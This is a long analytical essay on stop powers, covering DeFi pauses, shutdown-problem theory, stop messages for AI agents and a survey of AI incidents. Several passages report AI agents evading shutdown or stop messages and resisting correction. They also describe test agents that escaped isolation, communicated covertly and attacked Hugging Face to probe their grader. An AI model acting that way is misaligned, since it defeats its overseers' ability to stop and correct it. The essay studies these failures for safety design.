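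Limits on the key would have mattered most at Parity. If the library's owner had been able to pause it but not destroy it, devops199 could have caused a serious nuisance, but the code would have survived. But narrow powers don't help in an emergency their designers didn't foresee. Sonic's team used a tool it had not yet formally introduced because it had nothing better, and is now discussing a governed emergency mechanism that would need a hard fork approved by validators.

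Merhej and colleagues recommend building freezes into the token's own contract, where they can block every way of moving the token, including permit. A case from the same month supports this. On 30 November 2025 an attacker stole from Yearn, a protocol that invests its users' deposits. The company behind one of the stolen tokens, pxETH, destroyed 857.49 of them in the attacker's wallet, worth about $2.4 million, and issued replacements to Yearn. The attacker could not have used a signed message to move those tokens, because they no longer existed. But every pxETH holder has to trust a company that can erase their balance. Stopping a thief who holds ten kinds of token would also require the help of ten issuers, some of whom may have no such power.

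Rehearsals are the easiest of these fixes and would have caught the most problems. A trial run on a copy of the blockchain could have exposed Aave's faulty cap, and Sonic's team could have tried to move stS out of a frozen test account. Before any automated agent gets control over a parameter, LlamaRisk also wants an independent review of what would happen if the agent made the most extreme change its limits allow. At Aave, that review would have had to consider the reference rate and its date together, because neither was dangerous alone.

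Testing takes time, and a co-signer who is asleep can hold up an urgent update. A delay would have done no harm in March, when the reference rate was already more than a year old, but it could do a lot of harm during an attack. It would therefore be sensible to require the second signature only for routine changes. Someone would still have to decide which changes count as emergencies, and a person with a stolen key would presumably claim that their change was one to avoid needing a second signature.

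## Formal models: when a power to stop is worth having

Most of these repairs make an emergency power safer by making it slower, so a protocol's designers have to decide how much speed is worth. Elem and Talmon propose a formula for that decision:

expected cost = standing cost + sum over incident types of [probability × (containment time × damage rate + disruption)]

Standing cost is what the power costs even if nobody uses it. The damage rate is how fast money leaves during an incident, and disruption is the harm a stop does to uninvolved users. Designers would estimate these for each possible authority and choose the one with the lowest total.

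The formula multiplies containment time by damage rate, so the estimated loss can exceed the amount available to steal. For a protocol with $100 million in deposits, a damage rate of $40 million an hour and a vote that takes three days would give a loss of $2.88 billion. The example below therefore caps the loss at the deposits.

### A worked example

Suppose a lending protocol holds $100 million and has a 5% chance each year of an attack that drains $40 million an hour. Stopping the protocol causes $1 million of disruption. Keyholders contain the attack in 30 minutes, a council in 75 minutes and a vote in 72 hours, roughly in line with the containment times in Elem and Talmon's data. The yearly standing cost is $1.5 million for keyholders, $0.6 million for a council and $0.1 million for a vote. The probability and dollar amounts are invented to show the method, so the totals don't estimate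 the costs of any real protocol.

When keyholders can stop the protocol, the thief gets $20 million before they do. Disruption adds $1 million, which brings the damage to $21 million. 5% of that is $1.05 million, and the standing cost of $1.5 million raises the total to $2.55 million a year. The table gives the other totals in millions of dollars a year, with a column for a protocol that nobody can stop.

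| Attack | Keyholders | Council | Vote | No power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million an hour | 2.55 | 3.15 | 5.15 | 5.00 |
| $40 million an hour, unnoticed for the first hour | 4.55 | 5.15 | 5.15 | 5.00 |
| Everything gone in five minutes | 6.55 | 5.65 | 5.15 | 5.00 |

If the thief needs only five minutes, the ranking reverses. All three authorities act too late to save any of the $100 million, so they differ only in their standing costs, which are highest for the keyholders. Having no power to stop would be cheapest. A vote is worse than having no power to stop in every row, because the money is gone before the votes are counted.

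The middle row matters because Elem and Talmon generally timed containment from the first alert. In this example, an hour's delay in detection costs a protocol with keyholders $2 million a year, more than the keyholders' standing cost. Such a protocol might gain more from better monitoring than from faster signing.

A real protocol faces both slow and fast attacks. With these inputs, keyholders are cheapest when fewer than 40% of attacks are the five-minute kind. Between 40% and about 74%, a council is cheapest, and above that the protocol is better off with no power to stop. If all attacks are slow, keyholders are worth their standing cost only when the chance of an attack is above 3% a year, and a council is the better choice between about 1.2% and 3%.

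Elem and Talmon conclude that delegated bodies are the "sweet spot" between speed and standing cost. The formula alone can't establish this, because it favours delegated bodies for some inputs and keyholders, a vote or nothing at all for others.

### Estimating the inputs

Elem and Talmon calculate the standing cost as market value × a discount × (1 − average sentiment). The discount is how much less a protocol is worth because somebody can override it. Sentiment is the average score of the forum and Twitter posts described earlier. At +0.028, it would reduce a standing cost of $1.5 million by only $42,000. The most hostile set of posts, at −0.267, would raise the same cost to $1.9 million, and keyholders would still be cheapest in the first row.

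The discount therefore matters much more than sentiment and is harder to observe. Elem and Talmon write that the posts validate the link between sentiment and standing cost, but the posts measure only sentiment. To show the link, they would need evidence that token prices or deposits change with sentiment.

They count disruption once per stop instead of multiplying it by containment time, which is the time before the stop. Otherwise, they argue, a stop that took three days to arrange would count as 144 times as destructive as one that took half an hour. This is a good reason to leave containment time out of the measure of disruption, but the length of the stop itself surely matters. A week-long halt of the Cosmos Hub would have hurt its users more than the actual halt of about a day.

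Their suggested estimate of disruption is even harder to defend, because it does not depend on how long the stop lasts. It multiplies daily trading volume by the share of activity affected, divides by the 1,440 minutes in a day, and adjusts for the community's attitude to intervention. For a protocol that trades $144 million a day, the estimated cost of a complete stop is $100,000 before the adjustment, or one minute's trading, whether the stop lasts an hour or a week.

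Elem and Talmon recommend treating standing cost and disruption as "structured thinking tools" rather than quantities a designer can measure with confidence. Their model also leaves out negotiation and legal pressure, which can determine how much money comes back.

### False alarms, unused switches and capture

The formula counts disruption only when an attack is real, but a needless pause disrupts users just as much. The hypothetical monitor in the discussion of Chainflip raised about five false alarms a year. If each one caused a pause, together the pauses would add $5 million to the keyholders' total and bring it to $7.55 million, well above the cost of having no power to stop.

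The opposite failure is a switch that nobody uses. Perez illustrates it with an escalator accident near Boston in February 2026, when riders passed a trapped man for more than twenty minutes and none pressed the marked stop button. But a button that anyone can press also makes needless stops more likely, and these can injure riders. In Zhou and colleagues' dataset, only 51 of the 87 protocols with a pause used it within 48 hours. If the keyholders in the example acted that often and otherwise lost everything, their total would be $4.18 million, more than that of a council that always acted.

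Elem and Talmon's calculation of the standing cost from market value and sentiment also has no term for capture, though designers could include it. A 1% yearly chance that someone steals the keys and takes all the deposits would add $1 million to the keyholders' cost. If the keys could only pause the protocol, the thief could cause no more than the $1 million of disruption, and the same risk would add $10,000.

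### The off-switch game

In these calculations, the system does nothing about its switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that can disable its own. When considering an action, the robot can act immediately and bypass human oversight, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to benefit that person, but it is unsure whether the action would.

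Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Its options are then worth:

- acting: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring to a perfect overseer: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational overseer is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, because the overseer blocks an action only when it is harmful. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad. The robot doesn't need any built-in respect for the switch, because the overseer's decision gives it useful information.

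If the overseer makes the wrong choice 20% of the time, deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, which is still the best option. In general, deferring is worth 6 − 14 × the error rate, so its value falls to zero at an error rate of about 43%. Above that, this robot would switch itself off, which is worth zero, because acting has a negative expected value.

A more confident robot is harder to stop. If it gives the good outcome a probability of 0.95, acting is worth 8.5 and deferring to the same overseer is worth only 7.4, so the robot would bypass the switch even though it still aims to benefit the person. It would defer only to an overseer who errs less than about 9.5% of the time.

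Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give a general result for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve:

incentive to defer = variance × responsiveness − |mean| × probability of correction

The mean is the value the robot expects from the action, and the variance measures its uncertainty about that value. Responsiveness is how much more likely the overseer is to allow an action as its value rises. A correction is a decision that overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is the value that deferring would lose if the switch went off at random. Uncertainty and a responsive overseer both make deferring more attractive, while a strong expectation that the action is good or bad makes it less attractive.

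A robot should sometimes ignore its overseer. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But the same calculation would let a system bypass competent operators if it wrongly judged them incompetent.

Designers can't solve this just by making the robot very uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot becomes less useful when it is more uncertain than the evidence warrants, and that it loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from.

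The original off-switch model also assumes that a person errs mostly when little is at stake, which may not hold. Under that assumption, an overseer who wrongly blocks a +10 action 20% of the time would wrongly allow a −20 action only about 6% of the time, so deferring would be worth 4.3 instead of 3.2. Emergencies can reverse this pattern, because the largest losses often come when people have the least time to think. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original model's assumptions about beliefs and errors "typically not realistic" and extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of error. The robot's choice then depends on only five statistics.

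Another limitation is that the game has only one decision, and the robot can learn what the person wants only from the person's response. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn more and then decide. An AI agent that can read its user's email or search the web has such sources.

### What the shutdown theorems claim

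The robot in the off-switch game wants what is best for its overseer. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) considers agents whose goals may differ from ours. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His three theorems suggest that such an agent is hard to design.

The first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent the press or try to cause it. The agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers what happens when it stays on, and try to cause it if it prefers what happens when it shuts down. This follows from six conditions, most of which seem sensible, such as that the agent thinks at least one step ahead. The most debatable is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering, not about tampering itself.

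The second theorem suggests that useful agents will seldom be neutral about the button. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one. Within runs of the same length, it prefers more facts to fewer. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. Suppose the agent is neutral between three facts in a short run and four in a long one. If its preferences are consistent and it can rank any two outcomes, it must prefer five facts in a long run to three in a short one. The agent can therefore be neutral about at most six of the 36 pairs. Each of the others, at least 30, could give it a reason to influence when it shuts down.

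The third theorem is that more patient agents will give up more to prevent shutdown. For example, an agent that would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today would also give up today's 50 to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101. Yet designers want patient agents because long tasks require patience.

These results are conditional, and Thornley does not claim that every capable agent will resist shutdown. The theorems are useful as a checklist, because designers can be sure that an agent won't tamper with its button only if they are sure that it violates at least one condition. He doubts that the obvious approach, training an aversion to tampering, is enough, because an agent could also build a decoy button, talk people out of pressing the real one or copy itself elsewhere. Nobody could be confident that the aversion covered every method or was strong enough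 to outweigh an unusually large gain. Thornley is also exploring agents that can't rank every pair of outcomes, and so might have no preference between running for a short time and running for a long time.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad replies that a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would do harm. An agent may prefer to stay on until someone asks it to stop, just as a dog may prefer to eat something disgusting but still drop it when its owner says so. The argument uses the same reasoning as the off-switch game and depends on similar assumptions. The agent has to care about what people want and think the person asking is competent enough for the request to count as evidence.

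*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) explicitly connects the two models by treating the shutdown problem as a special case of a game in which an AI assists a person. It notes that the usual version of the shutdown problem has no option to defer. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether an agent can ask the person, and whether it would learn anything from the answer.

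Thorstad criticizes the argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He argues convincingly that an agent that doesn't do everything people want might still heed an emphatic warning of disaster. But an ordinary kill switch has to work in less dramatic situations too. An agent that is spending its user's money on the wrong thing may see little reason to think that continuing is harmful, and could treat a shutdown request as an obstacle to its task. Finding out how often real agents do this requires tests such as *ShutdownMod* (2026), which inserts shutdown requests into recorded agent tasks.

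Thorstad also objects that one proposed solution makes agents perform worse. Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid games to be neutral about how long a game lasts, so that the agents would have no reason to prolong it. A perfectly neutral agent chooses each length equally often. If a short game offers one coin and a long one offers 100, it averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent that always chose the long game would get 100. This is a standing cost in Elem and Talmon's formula, because the agent performs worse even if nobody ever tries to shut it down.

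### When people expect a halt

People can also react to a stop before it happens. Circuit breakers on stock exchanges trigger when the market falls by a set amount. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) modelled such a market and found that volatility and trading rise sharply as prices approach the trigger, which makes a halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. Investors who fear they won't be able to sell later have a reason to sell now, and their sales push the price towards the trigger. According to MIT Sloan's summary of the model, merely having a circuit breaker generally lowers prices.

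China's market-wide circuit breakers halted trading on 4 and 7 January 2016. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that they failed to stabilise the market and contributed to volatility. Some evidence also suggests that one limit can strengthen the pull of another on prices. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined stocks that reached their individual price ceilings during a market collapse. On one measure, the pull of those ceilings grew six-fold as the market index came within 3% of the level that triggers a general halt, but the sample was small.

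A halt can still be worthwhile. Chen and colleagues found that a circuit breaker can make investors better or worse off overall. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy reports that most theoretical results are unfavorable to halts, though price limits may benefit society in some cases.

Users of a DeFi protocol could have a similar reason to hurry. If a vault owes its depositors $100 million but has lost $20 million to a thief, pausing before anyone withdraws and sharing the loss equally gives everyone 80 cents on the dollar. If depositors with $50 million withdraw in full before the pause, the others have claims of $50 million on the remaining $30 million and get 60 cents on the dollar. Anyone who expects a pause is therefore better off withdrawing first, and the more people do so, the less the remaining depositors recover.

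A pause that triggers automatically when withdrawals are unusually high could make this worse, since every withdrawal brings the pause closer. For stock markets, *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes a trigger based on volatility instead of a fixed price, which weakens the magnet effect in its model. That result doesn't obviously carry over to a vault, where the rush to withdraw could itself set off the trigger.

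DeFi data neither show such a rush nor rule it out. Elem and Talmon did not record how much money users withdrew before an intervention. Many emergency pauses also come as a surprise, unlike a stock market halt at a published price, so users may have had little chance to anticipate them. Researchers could use the public ledger to test for a rush by comparing withdrawals between the first public alert and the pause with withdrawals from similar protocols that had no pause. They would need this comparison because users also withdraw because of the theft itself, whether or not they expect a halt.

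### Who has a reason to avoid the stop

A smart contract has no preference about staying on, so it doesn't hide from its keyholders or copy itself to another address when they are about to pause it. Thornley makes a similar point about MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing AI. It doesn't know that people could shut it down and couldn't prevent them from doing so, so its goals don't affect whether it stops. The theorems about shutdown therefore don't apply to a DeFi protocol, and a successful pause is no evidence that a more capable agent would accept one.

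But the protocol's users and attackers do have a stake, which undermines the assumption in Elem and Talmon's formula that the damage rate is independent of the containment time. A thief who knows that keyholders can respond in half an hour has a reason to take everything in five minutes. In the worked example, that would raise the keyholders' cost from $2.55 million to $6.55 million, and the protocol would have been better off without them. Some attacks take many transactions, so not every thief can work that fast, and a quick stop may still be worthwhile. To find out, designers would need to know how attackers change their methods when a protocol gains a faster stop, which the averages from past attacks don't show.

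Like the people around it, an AI agent might respond to the switch. If it learns what triggers a stop, it could stay just below the threshold or finish a harmful action before anyone notices. An agent with no fear of being turned off could still do this if avoiding interruption made it more likely to complete its task.

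## Tests: automatic triggers replayed on past attacks, and stop commands tried on AI agents

Researchers can rerun an attack on a smart contract almost exactly, because the blockchain keeps the attacker's transaction and the state of every contract at that moment. They add a protective rule to the contract and check whether the same transaction now fails. Then they replay ordinary users' transactions to count how many the rule would have blocked by mistake. These replays are the best available evidence on automatic rules, which are the only triggers fast enough to stop a theft carried out in a single transaction.

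### Rules learned from past transactions

*Demystifying Invariant Effectiveness for Securing Smart Contracts* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested 23 kinds of rule on 27 attacks from 2020 to 2022. The attacks hit 42 contracts and cost more than $2 billion. The researchers' tool, Trace2Inv, learns limits, such as the largest withdrawal so far, from 70% of a contract's earlier transactions. The researchers used the other 30% to measure how often those limits would stop ordinary users.

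Automatic triggers can work because attacks tend to look unusual. In October 2020 a thief took about $33.8 million from Harvest Finance, a protocol that invests its users' deposits. The attack transaction withdrew more USDC than any before it. It also used more gas, the unit in which Ethereum measures computation, and was the first to make a withdrawal through another contract.

The table shows six of the rules. Its last column counts the blocked attacks that an attacker who knew the rule could have adapted to earn a similar profit.

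| Rule | Attacks blocked, of 27 | Average false alarms | Blocked attacks that could be adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on gas available to a function | 18 | 2.4% | 17 |
| Limit on values used to calculate a payment | 18 | 1.6% | 6 |
| Limit on tokens leaving at once | 17 | 0.4% | 5 |
| Calls from ordinary user accounts only | 15 | 0.2% | 0 |
| No deposit and withdrawal by one user in the same block | 11 | 0% | 1 |
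| Fixed range for reported prices | 5 | 22.3% | 0 |

The gas limit ties for the most attacks blocked, but it would be nearly useless against an informed attacker, who could pass the function a different amount of gas. A limit on withdrawals is harder to get around, because taking out a lot of tokens is the point of the attack, while using a lot of gas is only a habit of attackers. The ban on depositing and withdrawing in the same block forces attackers to spread the attack over several transactions. They then can't rely on a flash loan, which 17 of the 27 attacks used, so they need their own money, and trading bots may act between the transactions.

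People made these judgements about adaptation by reading the attacks. Nobody rewrote an attack and ran it against the rule, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge they may have missed some ways around their rules.

The rule that admits only ordinary user accounts looks best in the table, with no adaptable attacks and few false alarms. But it shuts out multisig wallets and other protocols, because these are contracts. In all ten wrongly blocked transactions the team sampled, the user had no simple way around the rule. All ten users sampled for the limit on tokens leaving at once could have split their withdrawals into smaller ones. The team also expected an Ethereum upgrade, then planned for late 2024 or early 2025, to make the user-account rule easy to bypass, which replaying attacks from 2022 could not test.

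Combining rules gave better results. One combination blocked 23 attacks with a false alarm rate of 3.99%, and another blocked 20 with a rate of 0.28%. The paper's abstract puts the 23 and the 0.28% in the same sentence, but no single combination achieved both. Both combinations include the user-account rule, so the upgrade could weaken them too. The team picked these combinations by trying many on the same 27 attacks, so they would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

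For a protocol with 1,000 legitimate transactions a day, a false alarm rate of 0.28% would make about three of them fail each day, and a rate of 3.99% about 40. That is annoying, but each false alarm stops only one transaction, while an automatic pause would lock out everyone. A much higher false alarm rate is therefore acceptable for an automatic rule than for a monitor connected to a pause. Two apparent false alarms turned out to be previously unreported thefts from Rari Capital and Yearn.

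On four contracts, the rules in these combinations added at most 0.68% to the gas that users paid. But this estimate depends on a cheaper way of storing data that programming tools did not yet fully support. Without it, the rules added 4.09% on one contract.

An older detector, TxSpector, did much worse on the same attacks. It recognised seven of the 27 and wrongly flagged 15.3% of ordinary transactions.

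### Rules written by people who knew the attack

One extra line of code is enough to stop some attacks. In April 2018 an attacker exploited BeautyChain, a token with a function that paid several people the same amount. The function multiplied the amount by the number of recipients and checked that the sender held at least the total. The attacker named two recipients and an amount of 2²⁵⁵. The total, 2²⁵⁶, was one more than the largest number the contract could store, so it wrapped round to zero and the check passed regardless of the sender's balance. A limit on the amount would have blocked the transaction.

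In *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals*, Bobadilla, Afrin and colleagues (2026) wrote rules like this for 28 attacks on Ethereum contracts. Two authors worked on each case for up to eight hours, with access to the post-mortem and a working copy of the attack. Each of the 28 rules blocked the attack it was written for.

The team attributes the perfect score to its method, because they included a case only if they found a rule that worked. They found no such rule for another 25 attacks, which they blamed on limited time and limited knowledge of the protocols. Counting those, they succeeded in 28 of 53 cases, or 53%, even though they knew exactly what the attacker had done. Developers know their own protocol better, but they have to write their rules before an attack, without knowing which part somebody will exploit.

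The team also replayed 108,637 earlier transactions. The rules changed the outcome of 1,526 of them, or 1.4%, for these reasons:

| Reason | Transactions |
|---|---|
| The rule forbade something the protocol allows | 870 |
| A numerical limit was too tight | 99 |
| Users did something the protocol's design never intended | 467 |
| Earlier attacks, or rescues by well-meaning hackers | 90 |

Only 6% of the affected transactions were attacks or rescues. The 1.4% average is also misleadingly low, because two contracts, BeautyChain and grok, supplied 93% of the replays and had almost no problems. Across the other contracts, the rules changed 1,522 of 7,838 transactions, or 19%. At Yearn, the new rule let only the protocol's governance call a function that a maintenance bot called on a schedule, and it blocked 88 of 93 transactions.

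Replays can exaggerate such mistakes because each transaction runs separately. Yearn's developers would presumably have noticed the first failure and corrected the rule before it blocked the bot 88 times. They would also have known about the bot. Still, the rule stopped the attack, and only the replay of ordinary traffic showed that it would have broken routine maintenance. Six of the 28 cases had no earlier traffic to replay, so nobody knows whether those rules would have blocked honest users.

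Software can't yet replace people who know the protocol. Three tools for generating rules reproduced only two of the 28 handwritten ones. This may not contradict Trace2Inv's results, because Bobadilla and colleagues did not include Trace2Inv and counted a rule only if it matched theirs exactly. A different rule might have blocked the same attack.

### Checking a transaction before it runs

The rules in these studies are part of the contract, while the Credible Layer, the system on Linea that drops a transaction before it can break a developer's rules, keeps them outside it. According to Linea's *Write and deploy assertions*, a separate program alongside the sequencer checks the rules, which can compare the contract before and after each simulated transaction.

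The contract's code doesn't have to change, so this could protect contracts that nobody can edit or pause any more. It could have protected Balancer's old pools, for example, if they had been on a network with such a system. The check runs off the blockchain, where it can do more computation than a contract normally could. Protocols choose whether to use it, and Linea named Euler, Malda, Denaria and Turtle Club as the first to do so.

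Circle's *Phylax Systems*, a directory entry for the company behind the system, claims more than the design supports. It says the rules ensure that no transaction "that would result in a hack" ever reaches the blockchain, which would require developers to foresee every hack.

Linea's own tutorial contains a counterexample to Elem and Talmon's claim that the system has no false positives. Its sample rule forbids any change of a contract's owner. The tutorial has developers test the rule by trying to transfer ownership with the owner's own key and watching the transaction fail. The software works as written, but for an owner who wants to sell the project or replace a compromised key, the blocked transfer is a false positive. Aave's price cap also worked as written when it caused the liquidation of sound loans.

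A better rule would let the owner transfer ownership after a delay or with a second signature, but an attacker could imitate each exception. The false alarm rate depends on how well the rule describes what honest users do, and developers can estimate that rate only by replaying real transactions, as the two studies did.

Linea presents the rules' permanence as an advantage because they work around the clock without human intervention, but the same would be true of a bad rule. New rules take effect only after a timelock, so developers can't add one during an attack.

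The rules are also public, so users can check what protects their money, but thieves can work out how much they can take without breaking a rule. Suppose a rule drops any transaction that removes more than 10% of a pool. A thief who takes 9% of what remains each time would have 61% of the pool after ten transactions. The rule would still help if the attack depended on a flash loan, or if the extra transactions gave somebody time to pause the pool, though in that second case it would still rely on people with the power to pause.

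Another weakness of learned rules is that an attacker may be able to influence what they learn. If a limit equals the largest withdrawal so far, an attacker can raise it before the attack by depositing a large sum and withdrawing it. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2023) audited a guard of this general kind and listed hidden attack patterns during the recording phase as a potential problem.

Somebody also has to make sure the network applies the rules. *Credible Blocks* proposes penalising the operators who assemble blocks if they let through a transaction that breaks a rule. Anyone could submit proof of the violation. Operators would then have a good reason to enforce every rule, even if it is badly written.

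### Stop messages for AI agents

A website's owner has no access to the AI agents that visit it. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* tests whether the owner could still stop a harmful agent by putting a message on a page for it to read. The test, KILLBENCH, gives agents 550 harmful tasks across eight scenarios, including collecting personal data and looking for security holes. The agents work on website copies built for the test. It covers five models and four ways of setting up an agent, one of which uses a model without safety training.

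Many agents refuse a harmful task before they reach the stop message. Of the agents that did reach it, the two most effective of the four messages stopped just under half on average. A legal warning stopped 23%, and the least effective message stopped 4%. Averaged over all the messages, GPT-5.2 stopped 46% of the time and Gemma 4 stopped 9% of the time. In the best combination of model, set-up and message, 98% stopped. But when the agents had instructions to ignore such messages, the rate for the most effective message fell from 57% to 16%. In other experiments, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

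An outsider can therefore sometimes halt an agent without access to its model, but the message is a request rather than a kill switch, because it works only if the agent complies. It is probably also less reliable in real use than in KILLBENCH, which guarantees that the agent sees the message. A real agent might never open the page, or might read it in a way that leaves the message out.

The messages also stopped harmless agents. Without a message, an agent running GPT-5.2 completed 79% of 250 harmless tasks. With the most effective message it completed 22%, and with two of the others, under 2%. If 1,000 agents visited a website and ten were malicious, then at the rates for GPT-5.2 the most effective message would halt about five of the ten and make about 560 harmless agents fail. The paper suggests that the website's owner could limit the damage by putting the message only on sensitive pages,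 such as account settings or payments.

These results leave it unclear why the agents stop. In the off-switch game, a robot defers because a person's decision gives it information about whether its action is harmful. An agent that abandons a harmless task has more likely just obeyed the text it read. The results for the model without safety training also suggest obedience. It ignored the legal warning almost completely, but the two strongest messages each stopped it in more than a third of runs. If obedience explains most of the effect, training agents to ignore instructions on web pages, a sensible protection against hijacking, would also make them harder to stop this way.

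### A recorded attack and an agent that can respond

A replay can show almost certainly whether a rule would have stopped a particular past transaction, because the same contract, transaction and rule always produce the same result. Bobadilla and colleagues failed to reproduce the original outcome in only 296 of their 108,637 replays, mostly because of differences in gas. A transaction that breaks the rule fails whether or not the sender cooperates. But a replay can't show how an attacker would respond, and a real thief whose first attempt failed would probably change something and try again.

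KILLBENCH's results are less certain because it includes a system that can respond. The same agent may stop in one run and carry on in the next, but the researchers ran each combination only once because of the cost. They also measured whether the agent stopped, not whether it would have succeeded in doing harm, so stopping an agent did not necessarily prevent harm.

Even so, KILLBENCH tests only how an agent first reacts to a message. The person who deployed the agent doesn't get to study the message, change the agent's instructions and try again. The closest test to this used agents told in advance to ignore such messages, and the messages worked much less well on them. For DeFi rules, the nearest equivalent is Trace2Inv's analysis of informed attackers, in which one of the two highest-scoring rules lost 17 of its 18 successes.

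Both kinds of test could include more rounds. Researchers could publish a rule on a copy of the blockchain and offer a reward to anyone who can still take the money. For AI agents, one team could write the stop message while another revises the agent after each failure. Every round could also include harmless tasks to measure how much the message disrupts other users.

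## The record so far of stopping AI systems, and the rules being written for it

Outside tests, people seldom stop an AI system while it is doing harm. The legal scholar Perez examined 1,213 reported incidents and found no stop of any kind in 972 of them (80%). In Elem and Talmon's data, nobody intervened in 78% of the DeFi exploits, but the similarity is probably a coincidence. Many of the AI incidents involve a fake video or a biased score, which does its damage as soon as someone publishes or uses it.

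### What stopped AI systems, and what was missing

Perez took his cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. In May 2026 it held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. He set 80 aside to develop his coding rules, and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400 independently. He then excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. In the 241 incidents where something did stop the system, the cause was usually an institution:

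| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a government or agency | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 | 13% |

In 2016 Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day after it began producing racist messages. In 2019 the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after flight software contributed to two crashes.

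The 80% figure depends partly on what counts as a stop. Perez's rules exclude a withdrawal that comes after the harm is over, so a shopping mall's decision to dock its security robots days after one hit a child does not count. Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after a car had killed a pedestrian, does count, though it is hard to see how the two cases differ.

The database also misses stops that worked without public notice. Anthropic rolled back some training of its Mythos Preview model in February 2026 and froze some training environments in April, but disclosed neither until August.

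Perez sorted the 972 incidents without a stop by what had been missing. In 340, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but either no one had the legal or institutional authority to order it (506 cases) or no one had built the technical means (126). Authority was missing in the case of COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. Critics documented its errors, but no institution was set up to withdraw it. A Tesla that drove under a white trailer in 2016 lacked the technical means, because its cameras did not distinguish the trailer from the bright sky.

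The table divides the same 632 incidents in two ways, first by the kind of harm and then by how independently the system acted.

| Incidents | Authority missing | Technical means missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Systems that only return an output | 467 | 71 | 87% |
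| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agents | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The finding that authority is usually what's missing depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez counted deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps because no law obliged anyone to remove them across borders. He also noted in his rules that nobody can reliably screen out such content in advance, so another researcher could reasonably call these gaps technical. Reclassifying about 190 of the 506 cases as technical would erase the majority, and 236 of the cases are informational harms. These figures come from the study's 4 October 2026 version. Press reports based on an earlier version give a different split.

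The coding was also uncertain. The two models agreed in only 60% of incidents on whether a stop had been feasible, and Perez's reliability score implies that they would have agreed in about 41% by chance. He has no such figure for the choice between legal and technical gaps. When he rechecked 24 harder cases on which the models had agreed, he changed five.

Of the 30 agents without technical means to stop them, 15 were vehicles, eight were robots and six were software agents. Six cases are too few to show whether agents that send emails or run code mostly lack an off switch or lack somebody with the authority to use it. People stopped agents in 32% of incidents and simpler systems in 18%, though Perez warns that the models were less reliable at judging how independently a system acted.

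Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved what Perez calls a resisting system. In 2022, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers after its operators first tried to correct it. Neither is clear evidence of a system avoiding shutdown, since an ordinary fault could explain both. The database snapshot predates the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

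### A stop by the victim

In that attack, agents escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards reduced, and about 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation. According to Perez, they communicated through a shared store of software components that they were meant to read but not modify. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and reached the open internet, and about 700 joined the attack. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the program grading the agents worked.

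Hugging Face's security team and its AI agents detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI established on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Perez writes that OpenAI traced the attack four days later, which fits if he counted from the disclosure, but that was a week after the attack ended.

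Hugging Face locked the agents out of its own systems, but only OpenAI could switch them off, and OpenAI did not know that it needed to. If some of the agents had turned to another company on 14 July, that company would have had to detect them itself. As in the Ronin theft, much of the delay came before the people with the controls knew there was a problem.

OpenAI later adopted a rule that its responders pause activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. The usual default is the reverse. At Chainflip, for example, nothing stopped until somebody had decided that the warnings were real.

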